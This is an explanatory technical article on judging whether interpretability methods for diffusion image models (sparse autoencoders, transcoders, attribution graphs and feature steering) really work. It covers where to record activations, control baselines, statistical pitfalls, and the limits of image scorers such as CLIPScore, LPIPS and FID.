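# Measuring whether interpretability methods for diffusion models work

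## What interpretability methods claim about image generators

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of text-to-image systems, work this way. Interpretability researchers study the vectors of numbers (activations) that pass between the network's layers, and try to explain how a prompt and a sample of noise become a particular picture. They usually present their results as either a grid of images on which some internal unit responds strongly, or one image before and after an edit to that unit. People are easily persuaded by these pictures, but the pictures support much less than researchers claim in the captions.

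### From noise to image

Training starts from real images and adds noise to them. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write the noised version of an image $x_0$ at timestep $t$ as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and the constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) towards 0 (almost pure noise) as $t$ rises. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. Generation runs the other way. A sampler draws pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, feeds the result back in at a lower timestep, and repeats. Peebles and Xie took 250 steps per image in their evaluations; faster models such as FLUX.1[schnell] can manage with four, and SANA-Sprint with one.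 The same weights run at every step, so a single layer yields a different activation each time, and a statement about "the activation at layer 12" is incomplete until it names the step.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant of diffusion called rectified flow. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) put the image and the noise at the two ends of a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and train the network to predict the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$ along it.

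Most of these models denoise a smaller array that represents the image, called a latent, rather than the pixels themselves. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a latent and whose decoder turns a latent back into pixels. They then ran diffusion in the latent space. For a 256×256 colour image, Peebles and Xie use a latent of 32×32 positions with four channels.

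Guidance, in full classifier-free guidance, strengthens the influence of the prompt or class label $c$. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, drop the label at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it ($\varnothing$). At each sampling step they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing).$$

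A weight of $w=0$ means no guidance. Peebles and Xie use a scale $s=1+w$, where $s=1$ means no guidance, so a "guidance scale of 4" in one paper is the same as a weight of 3 in another.

With guidance, every step involves two predictions and two sets of activations, so the effect of editing activations depends on whether the edit is applied to both. Suppose an edit shifts each prediction by the same amount $\delta$. Applying it to both shifts the guided result by $(1+w)\delta-w\delta=\delta$. Applying it only to the conditional prediction shifts the result by $(1+w)\delta$, which is five times as much at $w=4$. Real networks are not this linear, but edits to the two passes do interact. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found in *One-Step is Enough* that adding a feature in both passes made its effects inhibit each other. They instead add the feature in the conditional pass and subtract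 it in the unconditional one.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

For years the denoising network was nearly always a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the latent through several resolutions to a bottleneck and then enlarges it again. The network takes in text through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query $Q$ from each image location and a key $K$ and value $V$ from each prompt token, then outputs $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$. The softmax term contains one weight for each pair of image location and prompt token, so these weights were an obvious choice to plot.

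Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and turns each patch into one vector, a patch token. With patches of 2×2 positions, a 32×32 latent gives 256 tokens. The largest model, DiT-XL/2, passes them through 28 blocks at a width of 1,152 numbers per token. Every block holds an attention sublayer, in which tokens exchange information, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream $h$:

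$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\odot F\big((1+\gamma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h)+\beta\big).$$

$F$ stands for either sublayer and $\mathrm{LN}$ for layer normalisation, which centres and rescales each token. The scale $\gamma$, shift $\beta$ and gate $\alpha$ come from the timestep and the class label, and are the same for all tokens. Peebles and Xie start every gate at zero, so that an untrained block returns its input unchanged, and call the design adaLN-Zero. The gate matters for interpretation because the same MLP output can add a lot to the residual stream at one timestep and little at another. DiT-XL/2 has no word tokens, and the class label acts only through $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so there are no word-to-patch weights to plot.

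Text-to-image transformers have to take in a whole prompt rather than just a label, and early ones such as PixArt kept cross-attention for this. Esser and colleagues introduced the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), which gives text tokens and image tokens separate weights but joins the two sequences for attention, so information flows in both directions. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) contrasts this with the U-Net, where convolution, cross-attention and self-attention have separate roles. FLUX.1 has 19 MM-DiT blocks, called double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that use one set of weights for both kinds of token. Cross-attention gives every block the same text embeddings, whereas the text tokens in an MM-DiT change from block to block, and by the middle of the network the token for "dress" also carries information from the image. A method that worked on a U-Net's fixed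 text embeddings may therefore not work on an MM-DiT.

### What the methods produce

Interpretability methods for these networks have four kinds of output: heat maps, directions, dictionary features and circuits.

A heat map marks the image regions that a method associates with a word. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes a map for each word by upscaling Stable Diffusion's cross-attention scores and averaging them over all attention heads and timesteps, so the map cannot show when the word had its influence. For MM-DiT models, *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) sends extra "concept" tokens through the network beside the prompt. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens don't attend to them, so the picture is unchanged. The map is computed from dot products between the attention outputs of concepts and patches. Both kinds of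 map can look like object outlines. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that attention maps are a useful signal of how the text conditioning spreads over the image, not ground-truth object masks.

A direction is a vector in activation space. Adding a multiple of it to the activations during generation is supposed to change one attribute of the image, such as age or colour. Researchers found many early examples in the U-Net's bottleneck. A simple way to find a direction is to take two matching images, one with the attribute and one without, and subtract the activations of the second from those of the first.

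Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z=\phi\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ keeps $z$ sparse. The TopK version keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Surkov and colleagues' best SAEs have 5,120 features, four times the length of the activation, and allow 160 of them to be active at once. The activation $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in a token, and the decoder direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It doesn't refer to human concepts, so the hope that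 each feature will match one has to be tested.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts the output of an MLP sublayer from that sublayer's input. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders on FLUX because an SAE describes activations at one point and does not show how a feature in one layer influences later features through the MLPs between them.

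A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that produces some behaviour. Mazur and colleagues look for circuits with attribution graphs. They run the model once, replace each MLP by its transcoder plus the recorded error, and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at the values from that run. With the set of active features held fixed as well, the rest is linear, and the input $h^*$ to a chosen feature splits exactly into a sum:

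$$h^*-b=\sum_j z_j v_j+\text{(reconstruction errors)}+\text{(input embeddings)}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of an earlier feature, $v_j$ measures how strongly its decoder direction affects the chosen feature through the frozen network, and $b$ collects the constants. The equation is exact only for that frozen copy, at one prompt, one position and one denoising step. A graph of this kind takes the attention pattern as given and explains how one feature became active, not how the whole image was produced.

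### Five claims and one feature

In a typical hypothetical case, a researcher trains an SAE on a diffusion transformer and finds a feature whose 64 most strongly activating image patches all show red cloth. She labels it "red fabric". She then adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates an image of a woman in a grey dress, and the dress turns red. A paper that shows the patches and the changed dress usually implies several of the following claims at once.

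| Claim | For this feature | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary reconstructs the activations | The SAE keeps what the model needs in order to draw the dress | Images degrade when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| The feature has the stated meaning | It is active on red fabric and on little else | It is equally active on bricks, or silent on most red fabric |
| Changing it has the stated effect | More of it makes fabric redder and leaves the rest alone | The face and the background change as well |
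| A component or path produces the behaviour | The model normally makes fabric red by way of this feature | Red dresses still appear when the feature is off |
| It acts at the stated time | It sets the colour in, say, the middle steps | An edit confined to those steps has no effect |

None of these claims follows from another. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers and found that some reconstruct their inputs almost perfectly even though hardly any of their features are ever active, which leaves little to interpret. A feature can also have a clear meaning without affecting the image. For example, it might register a colour that earlier layers have already determined and that later layers read from somewhere else. Its activations would then track red fabric perfectly, but editing it would not change the image.

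Showing that a feature affects a model's output does not establish that the feature is the mechanism behind that output. FLUX contains a feature that is active on red regions, and Mazur and colleagues strongly suppressed it on prompts such as "a white stop sign", where the model tends to paint the object red against instructions. The share of images that stayed red fell from 62.9% to 43.8%, so the feature clearly matters, but the model still often produced red with the feature suppressed.

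### Why a grid of pictures settles so little

The grid for "red fabric" shows only the patches where the feature is most active. Suppose the researcher ran her SAE on 10,000 images of 256 tokens each and the feature was active on 1% of the tokens, or 25,600. A grid of 64 patches shows 0.25% of those. If the top 64 each have an activation of 20 and the others average 2, the grid accounts for about 2.4% of what the feature contributes to the reconstructions. The other 97.6% could come from brick, sunburnt skin and autumn leaves. The 64 patches also fit the labels "red surfaces", "fabric" and "saturated warm colours, strongest in folds". To choose between these labels, she needs red things that are not cloth and cloth that is not red, and ranking by activation doesn't select for either.

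The label a feature gets also depends on which images are used to interpret it. Mazur and colleagues describe their red feature as active on red regions of any object, but a grid drawn from fashion photographs would make it look like a feature for "red fabric". Automated labelling from top patches can mix up concepts in a similar way. Xu and colleagues match text queries against the average embedding of each feature's 64 strongest patches. For "red dress", the direct match could favour a feature that mostly reflected the dress, so they had to subtract the query "dress" to isolate the colour. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, add that top-activating examples establish only a correlation between a concept and the image, and they doubt labels based on a few dozen images.

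Researchers also choose which features to show. If only one in a hundred of Surkov and colleagues' 5,120 features had a clear meaning, that would still give 51 convincing rows of images, more than any paper prints. Mazur and colleagues are unusually open about their search. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, and they kept a graph when it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. Most readers of a picture grid don't know how many features were inspected to produce it.

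Researchers can also select the intervention strength after seeing the scores. Xu and colleagues state plainly that they report, for each image, the strength that gave the best score on the target. The best of several noisy scores tends to be above zero even for a direction unrelated to the target, so any comparison direction must get the same choice of strengths.

The before-and-after picture has its own weakness, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change an image. Xu and colleagues add to each selected token a vector of length $\rho R(t)$, where $R(t)$ is the typical length of the model's activations at that step. At $\rho=0.30$, every token inside the target region moves by nearly a third of its usual length, whatever the direction represents. A visible change is weak evidence for the label unless a random vector of the same length changes the image less. For one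 of their "red dress" features, raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain on the target but nearly doubled the change outside the dress, which someone looking only at the dress would miss.

In a starker example, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, which they picked by how much more active each was on the prompt than on a neutral one. Red remained in only 0.8% of the images. A figure captioned "red removed" would have been accurate, but the edit destroyed the object in 75.8% of the images, and the requested colour appeared in 23.3%, compared with 36.2% without the edit.

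Pictures are still a good source of hypotheses. Surkov and colleagues built an app for painting features onto images by hand. After using it, they suspected that different blocks of the U-Net handle composition, detail and style, and they then built a benchmark of nine kinds of edit to measure how far this was true.

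## Choosing what to record, what to compare against and how much to sample

Before she computes any score, the researcher with the "red fabric" feature has to choose which activations to record, what to compare her feature with, which features and images to include, and how many images to generate. Later analysis can't make up for a layer she didn't record or a comparison she didn't run.

### Where to record

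The three obvious places to record in each block of a diffusion transformer are the residual stream after the block, the block's update (its output minus its input), and the output of the MLP sublayer.

The residual stream contains everything the network has written so far. If a researcher finds a red feature after block 14, she can conclude that information about red is available at that depth, but block 3 may have written it. Xu and colleagues record the residual stream, as do Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on FLUX in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. The residual stream is suitable for reading out or steering a concept, where it doesn't matter which layer wrote it.

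Surkov and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on each block's update to learn what that block is responsible for. A feature of the update represents something the block adds, although the block may only have copied it from another patch through attention. Recording the MLP output narrows this further, because an MLP processes each patch separately. In a DiT, researchers should also note whether they record the output before or after the gate $\alpha$, because only the gated output reaches the residual stream.

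How well a method scores can depend on which block is recorded. Xu and colleagues recorded five evenly spaced layers of Nitro-1-PixArt, a one-step version of PixArt, and measured evidence coverage, the share of sampled features that are active on at least 64 different images. For one type of SAE trained with the same recipe at each layer, coverage was 75.5% at layer 8, 52.2% at layer 14 and 97.8% at layer 20. Surkov and colleagues recorded four of the 11 transformer blocks in their U-Net, the ones they had found to affect the image most. That saves computation but doesn't show what the other seven blocks do.

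Timesteps raise a similar problem. Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on single-step generations, where the network's input is pure noise, and they list other timesteps as future work. Surkov and colleagues also trained on a single step, but then checked that explained variance stayed high over 4-step and 20-step generation. Pooling timesteps also creates a problem of scale. FLUX's residual vectors grow about tenfold in length over the timesteps, which means about a hundredfold in squared error, so an SAE trained on the raw mixture will mostly fit the steps with the largest activations. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) takes six timesteps from a 50-step process and standardises each one separately.

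Guidance uses a conditional and an unconditional pass at each step, and either or both can be recorded. Yeung and colleagues record and steer only the conditional pass, so their features describe how Stable Diffusion processes an image with the prompt, not the unconditional prediction that guidance subtracts. Recording both passes is worth the extra storage for testing whether a feature depends on the prompt. Both receive the same noisy latent at any given step, so a difference in the feature's activation can only come from the prompt.

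Finally, an MM-DiT has both text tokens and image tokens. Xu et al. and Shabalin et al. use image tokens, which have a position in the picture, so a feature's activations can be compared with an object's outline. A feature found on text tokens supports a claim about how the model represents the prompt, which can't be tested against a grid of image patches. Mixing both kinds of token in one dictionary is risky without rescaling, because the norms of FLUX's text tokens suddenly become much larger at the last double-stream block.

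### What to compare against

Most scores mean little without a control to compare them with. The table lists the controls that a researcher should consider and what she would have to conclude if one of them scored as well as her feature.

| Control | What to run | If it does as well as the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The same edit with a random vector of equal length | Any push of that size has the effect |
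| Mismatched feature | The same edit with a feature for something else | The effect isn't specific to this feature |
| Single neurons | The same test on the network's own MLP neurons | The dictionary was unnecessary |
| Principal components | The same test on the directions of greatest variance | Sparse features add nothing to the coarsest structure |
| Frozen dictionary | An SAE with part of its weights fixed at random values | The score doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
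| Random network | An SAE trained on a network with random weights | The score reflects the data or the architecture |
| Dense difference | An edit with the difference between two images' activations | The edit doesn't need sparse features |
| Changed prompt | A request for the change in words | The edit doesn't need access to the activations |

Shabalin and colleagues found that most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream lies in its first few dozen principal components. In a residual stream of width 1,152, a direction drawn uniformly at random puts on average only 30/1,152, or 2.6%, of its squared length into any given 30 dimensions. It therefore pushes activations mostly in directions where they hardly vary, which may have no effect on the model's output or may ruin it. She should add a second set of random directions with the same covariance as the activations, scaled to the same length.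 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes both ways of drawing random vectors for its dictionaries.

A mismatched feature is a stricter control, because its direction comes from the same dictionary. Xu and colleagues used one when they suppressed artistic styles. Suppressing the matching feature removed the style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0% of Nitro's, according to a classifier, while the edit for a different style removed it from 3.5% and 1.2%. However, their edit applies only where the chosen feature's activation exceeds a threshold. A mosaic feature may rarely exceed that threshold on a watercolour, in which case the control changed almost nothing. The comparison shows that the editing procedure doesn't destroy styles by itself, but an equally large change in another direction might still do so.

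Surkov and colleagues compared their SAE features with 51,200 MLP neurons per block and with a dense difference, which transfers the whole activation inside an object's mask from one image to another. For a given amount of overall change, SAE features brought the image closer to the edit prompt in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting an object. They also call the dense difference "highly effective", and the SAE edit approached the dense one as they transferred more features at full strength. An edit that uses very many features is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

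*Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which studies diffusion models that generate text, is a good template for comparing steering methods fairly. It compares SAE steering with three baselines: the difference of two class means, the weights of a logistic regression and the first principal component. All three are applied at the same layers and denoising steps as the SAE and over the same range of strengths, with 200 samples per condition. A full set of baselines also includes a rewritten prompt. Rewriting the prompt is easy, but it can rearrange the whole picture, so steering a feature can be worse at making the requested change and still better at preserving the rest of the image. Xu and colleagues report both a rewritten prompt and a dense difference as baselines.

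### Dictionaries from random networks

An SAE trained on a random network is a baseline worth including, because in language models such SAEs score surprisingly well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies whose weights were replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. A language model explained each sampled feature from text that activated it, then tried to use the explanation to tell activating tokens from others. In many settings the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and so was explained variance. But scores fell to near chance in a further control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

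This result doesn't settle whether SAEs work in general. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features from the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer language models and chess-playing transformers in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones. She has to run the comparison herself because it can come out either way.

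Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised the SAE's dictionary. They fixed the decoder directions at random values, kept them close to their random starting point, or fixed the encoder. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. Since an SAE that could hardly learn its directions can score 0.87 on automated interpretability, roughly 0.87 is the baseline for judging a trained SAE's score.

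Both of these experiments used language models, so their numbers may not hold for images. But Shabalin and colleagues raise the same worry about FLUX. They say their automated scores might reflect simple traits such as colour, and they leave the question to future work.

The random-network control has to be adapted for a diffusion transformer (DiT), because an untrained DiT's gates start at zero and the SAE would receive only the embedded noisy latent. Replacing the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did, avoids this. A random network also can't generate images, so the researcher has to feed it noisy latents saved from the trained model's runs. At low noise, these latents already contain the image's content, such as a red dress. At pure noise they contain nothing of the image, but the random network still receives each patch's position.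 A feature that responds only to patches at the top edge will therefore have many skies among its top examples and look like a sky feature.

A negative result needs a control too, because the method may be unable to detect what it is looking for. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered only 43%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared language-model circuits for rare and common tokens. The circuits contained different connections, but they found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed anything different. Their procedure did detect a difference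 in function in small transformers they had trained, in which two rules relied on different components, and this check makes their negative result much easier to interpret.

### Rules against hand-picking

The simplest protection is to choose features by a rule that doesn't depend on how they look. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 of the 18,432 features in each dictionary before filtering out those with too little evidence. With a sample of this size, an estimate of 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points. For one SAE at layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, none of the 184 features had enough evidence. The upper 95% limit on the share of features with enough evidence is then about 3/184, or 1.6%, so the dictionary could still contain about 300 of them.

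Filtering features before sampling changes what the results apply to. Shabalin and colleagues scored only active features, so their results apply to those features and not to the whole dictionary. This is reasonable if the paper also reports the share of dead features.

Filtering images has the same effect. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples for each of nine kinds of edit and kept those whose unedited images showed the relevant objects, correctly outlined. This left between 20 and 47 examples of each kind, 296 in all. Checking the images before editing protects against discarding failed edits, but the results apply only to prompts that the model already draws well. Xu and colleagues also chose their ten artistic styles before looking at any intervention, using only styles that a classifier recognised with at least 80% accuracy in ordinary images.

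She also needs different images for choosing a feature and for testing it. Suppose she has 50 images with red fabric and 50 without, and picks the feature that separates them best. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive image has a higher activation than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. With 50 images on each side, a useless feature's AUROC has a standard error of

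$$\sqrt{\frac{50+50+1}{12\cdot 50\cdot 50}}\approx 0.058.$$

Among 18,432 independent features that carry no information, the best will score 0.73, about four standard errors above chance. On new images, its score drops back to 0.5.

A feature chosen on one set of images needs testing on images from different prompts, because new images from the same prompts may repeat the scene or phrase it responds to. Xu and colleagues chose a feature to detect nudity using one set of labelled images, then tested it on 118 images from different scenes and prompt templates. Selection on the first set can't explain its score of 0.980 on the second.

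The same applies to intervention strengths. Xu and colleagues picked the best of ten strengths, between 0.05 and 1.50, for each image. Even if the ten scores differed only by independent noise, the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. A researcher can instead choose one strength on tuning prompts and keep it fixed, or report the results at every strength. Yeung and colleagues use a fixed grid of strengths in units of the activations' standard deviation, which also makes methods comparable when their directions have different natural sizes.

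### How many images are enough

Sample sizes in this field look enormous because every image contains hundreds of tokens. With 2,000 images of 256 patches she has 512,000 tokens. But neighbouring patches often show the same object, and all the patches of an image share one prompt and exchange information through attention. If a feature's activations on two tokens of the same image have correlation $r$, the variance of its mean over $n$ images with $m$ tokens each is

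$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With $r=0.1$ it equals $1+255\times0.1=26.5$, so the 512,000 tokens carry about as much information as 19,300 independent ones. If the feature is active on 1% of the tokens, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.97% to 1.03%. Accounting for the design effect makes the interval about five times as wide, from 0.86% to 1.14%.

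More tokens per image hardly help. Xu and colleagues evaluated dictionaries on 1,000 prompts, which gave 1,024,000 tokens for SANA-Sprint and 4,096,000 for Nitro. At $r=0.1$ both are worth just under 10,000 independent tokens. The true correlation differs between features, and a feature for night scenes will have a far higher one than a feature for buttons. She can estimate it as

$$r=\frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W},$$

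where $B$ is $m$ times the variance of the image means and $W$ is the average variance within an image.

Recording more timesteps does not replace sampling more images, because activations at different timesteps of the same image are correlated. Yeung and colleagues used a linear model to predict activations in Stable Diffusion from those recorded ten sampler steps earlier, and it explained 67% of the variance.

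She can skip the formula and use a bootstrap over images. She draws 2,000 images with replacement from her 2,000, keeps the tokens of each drawn image together, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For explained variance, she has to recompute the total error and the total variance each time, because averaging a ratio per image gives a different quantity. If she generated several images per prompt, she should draw prompts and keep their images together. Yeung and colleagues bootstrap over images or pairs of prompts. They drew 1,000 resamples of Surkov and colleagues' 296 pairs, keeping each pair intact.

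The unit to resample for a confidence interval depends on the claim. Xu and colleagues' steering benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 concepts with ten contexts each, so an interval for new concepts should resample the 100 concepts. The "±" values in their results are standard deviations over three generation seeds. They measure how much the average changes with the noise, and would stay small even if the method failed on half of all new concepts. An interval computed over images also leaves out the variation from retraining the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between training seeds in one language-model SAE (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

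Pairing is the cheapest way to gain precision. She should generate the edited image, the control and the unedited image from the same prompt and the same noise, and analyse the differences. To detect an average difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% level, she needs about

$$n\approx 7.84\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, and paired scores have a correlation of 0.9. Then 157 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.005. With unrelated images she would need 1,568 in each group. Papers that report no effect should give the smallest effect they could have found. Bayat Makou and colleagues do this: depending on the model, their test had 80% power only for differences in accuracy of at least 0.013 to 0.026.

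The last correction is for the number of features. If she tests all 18,432 at the 5% level and none of them is related to red fabric, about 922 will still pass. To get a list of candidate features, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,k/M$, and keeps the first $k$ features. On average, at most about 5% of the list will be false discoveries, as long as the tests are independent or positively related.

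If she wants to claim that a particular feature is real, she needs a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 18,432 gives $2.7\times10^{-6}$, which a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles cannot reach. A better way is to shuffle the labels "red fabric" and "no red fabric" between whole images, record the highest score that any feature achieves, and repeat this 1,000 times. Her feature passes if its score is higher than 95% of those maxima. She must not shuffle labels between patches, because that would treat the 512,000 tokens as independent again.

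## Choosing the scorers for generated images

When the researcher adds her "red fabric" feature and the grey dress changes, she needs a way to turn the new image into a number. She may want to know whether the dress is red, how much the face and the background have changed, or whether the images still look like the model's normal output. She needs a different scorer for each question, and each scorer's typical errors can look like an effect of the feature.

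### Image-text similarity

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns an image $I$ into a vector $E_V(I)$, the other turns a text $q$ into a vector $E_T(q)$, and training made the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,q)=\frac{E_V(I)\cdot E_T(q)}{\|E_V(I)\|\,\|E_T(q)\|}.$$

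CLIPScore is a rescaled version of this cosine, and SigLIP 2 is a newer pair of encoders from Google that researchers use in the same way. The score takes little compute and works for any text, so she can score "red dress" without training a classifier. The raw value means little by itself, so she should use the difference in score between the edited and unedited images for the same text.

Similarity scores such as CLIPScore work best with one object and one attribute. *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark that checks images with an object detector, compared CLIPScore and the detector with human answers. CLIPScore agreed with people slightly more often than the detector did on single objects and colours, but 22 percentage points less often on counting.

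Scenes with several objects are harder to score. A red dress by a grey wall and a grey dress by a red wall can get nearly the same score for "red dress", because the cosine depends mostly on which words apply somewhere in the image. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) calls such representations "bag-of-words-style". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the fault to a mismatch between the two encoders. A linear classifier can recover which colour belongs to which object from either embedding, but the image and text embeddings encode it differently. Newer encoders still have the problem. On one test in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 reached 33.7% accuracy when it had to match the parts of a description separately and 18.9% when it had to match them jointly. Cropping to the dress before scoring removes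 the wall, which is a good reason to score a region, as Xu and colleagues do with SigLIP 2 in D-Scope.

A score can also rise while image quality falls. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), image models edited pictures in five successive steps. The mean CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale, while human quality ratings fell by 44.2% on average. *KnowVis* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.22 between CLIPScore and human labels for images that depend on factual knowledge, and negative correlations in the formal sciences.

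### Distance between two images

To measure what else an edit changed, she has to compare the image with its unedited twin. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a recognition network and compares their features at several layers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) gives it as

$$d(I,I')=\sum_\ell \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\Big\|w_\ell\odot\big(\hat\phi_\ell(I)_{hw}-\hat\phi_\ell(I')_{hw}\big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

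Here $\hat\phi_\ell(I)_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $\ell$, $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the layer's height and width, and the channel weights $w_\ell$ are trained on human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference.

LPIPS detects small local changes well, but it also picks up harmless ones. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that LPIPS came into use for judging compressed images, where the original and the copy line up pixel by pixel. If an edit moves a bookcase slightly to the left, the LPIPS score may be high even though no viewer would mind the change.

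DreamSim, which its developers also trained on human judgements, responds more to objects and their arrangement. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether it rates two crops from one real texture as closer than a real crop and a synthetic imitation, as it should. Over 10,000 pairs for each way of making the imitation, DreamSim gave the expected order more consistently than LPIPS. However, *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics* also mentions a preliminary finding that DreamSim penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background, which would make it less suitable for checking whether editing a dress has damaged the room behind it.

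A third option is the cosine between two embeddings from DINO, a family of image encoders trained without captions. A small change can be lost in a single vector for the whole image, so comparing patch by patch is better. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) does this for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 by averaging the cosines of corresponding patches inside a mask, and averages a map of LPIPS values over the same region. To measure off-target change, her mask should cover everything outside the dress except a margin around it. Feature vectors near the edge depend on pixels from both sides, so including them would add some of the new red to the measured background change.

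### FID and its successors

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It passes both through Inception-v3, an image classifier, takes a 2,048-dimensional feature vector from each image, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

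Lower is better. This is the squared distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances, so FID ignores any difference beyond them.

FID is a good way to check whether a model's output as a whole has degraded, for instance after an SAE's reconstructions have replaced the model's activations. It is useless for judging a single edit. FID is computed without the prompts, so it would stay the same if the images for two prompts were swapped. A successful edit can even worsen FID, since a set of images in which every dress is red is further from ordinary photographs.

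Sample size affects the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) more than most users expect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved for Gaussian data that the usual estimate from $n$ images with $d$ features has a bias of order $d^2/n$ in the worst case, while its random error is only of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ is large. Repeated estimates can therefore agree closely and still be wrong. They cite a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. Using the same $n$ for both models doesn't solve the problem, because the bias can differ between models, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out. With 2,000 images, the sample covariance of 2,048 features doesn't have full rank.

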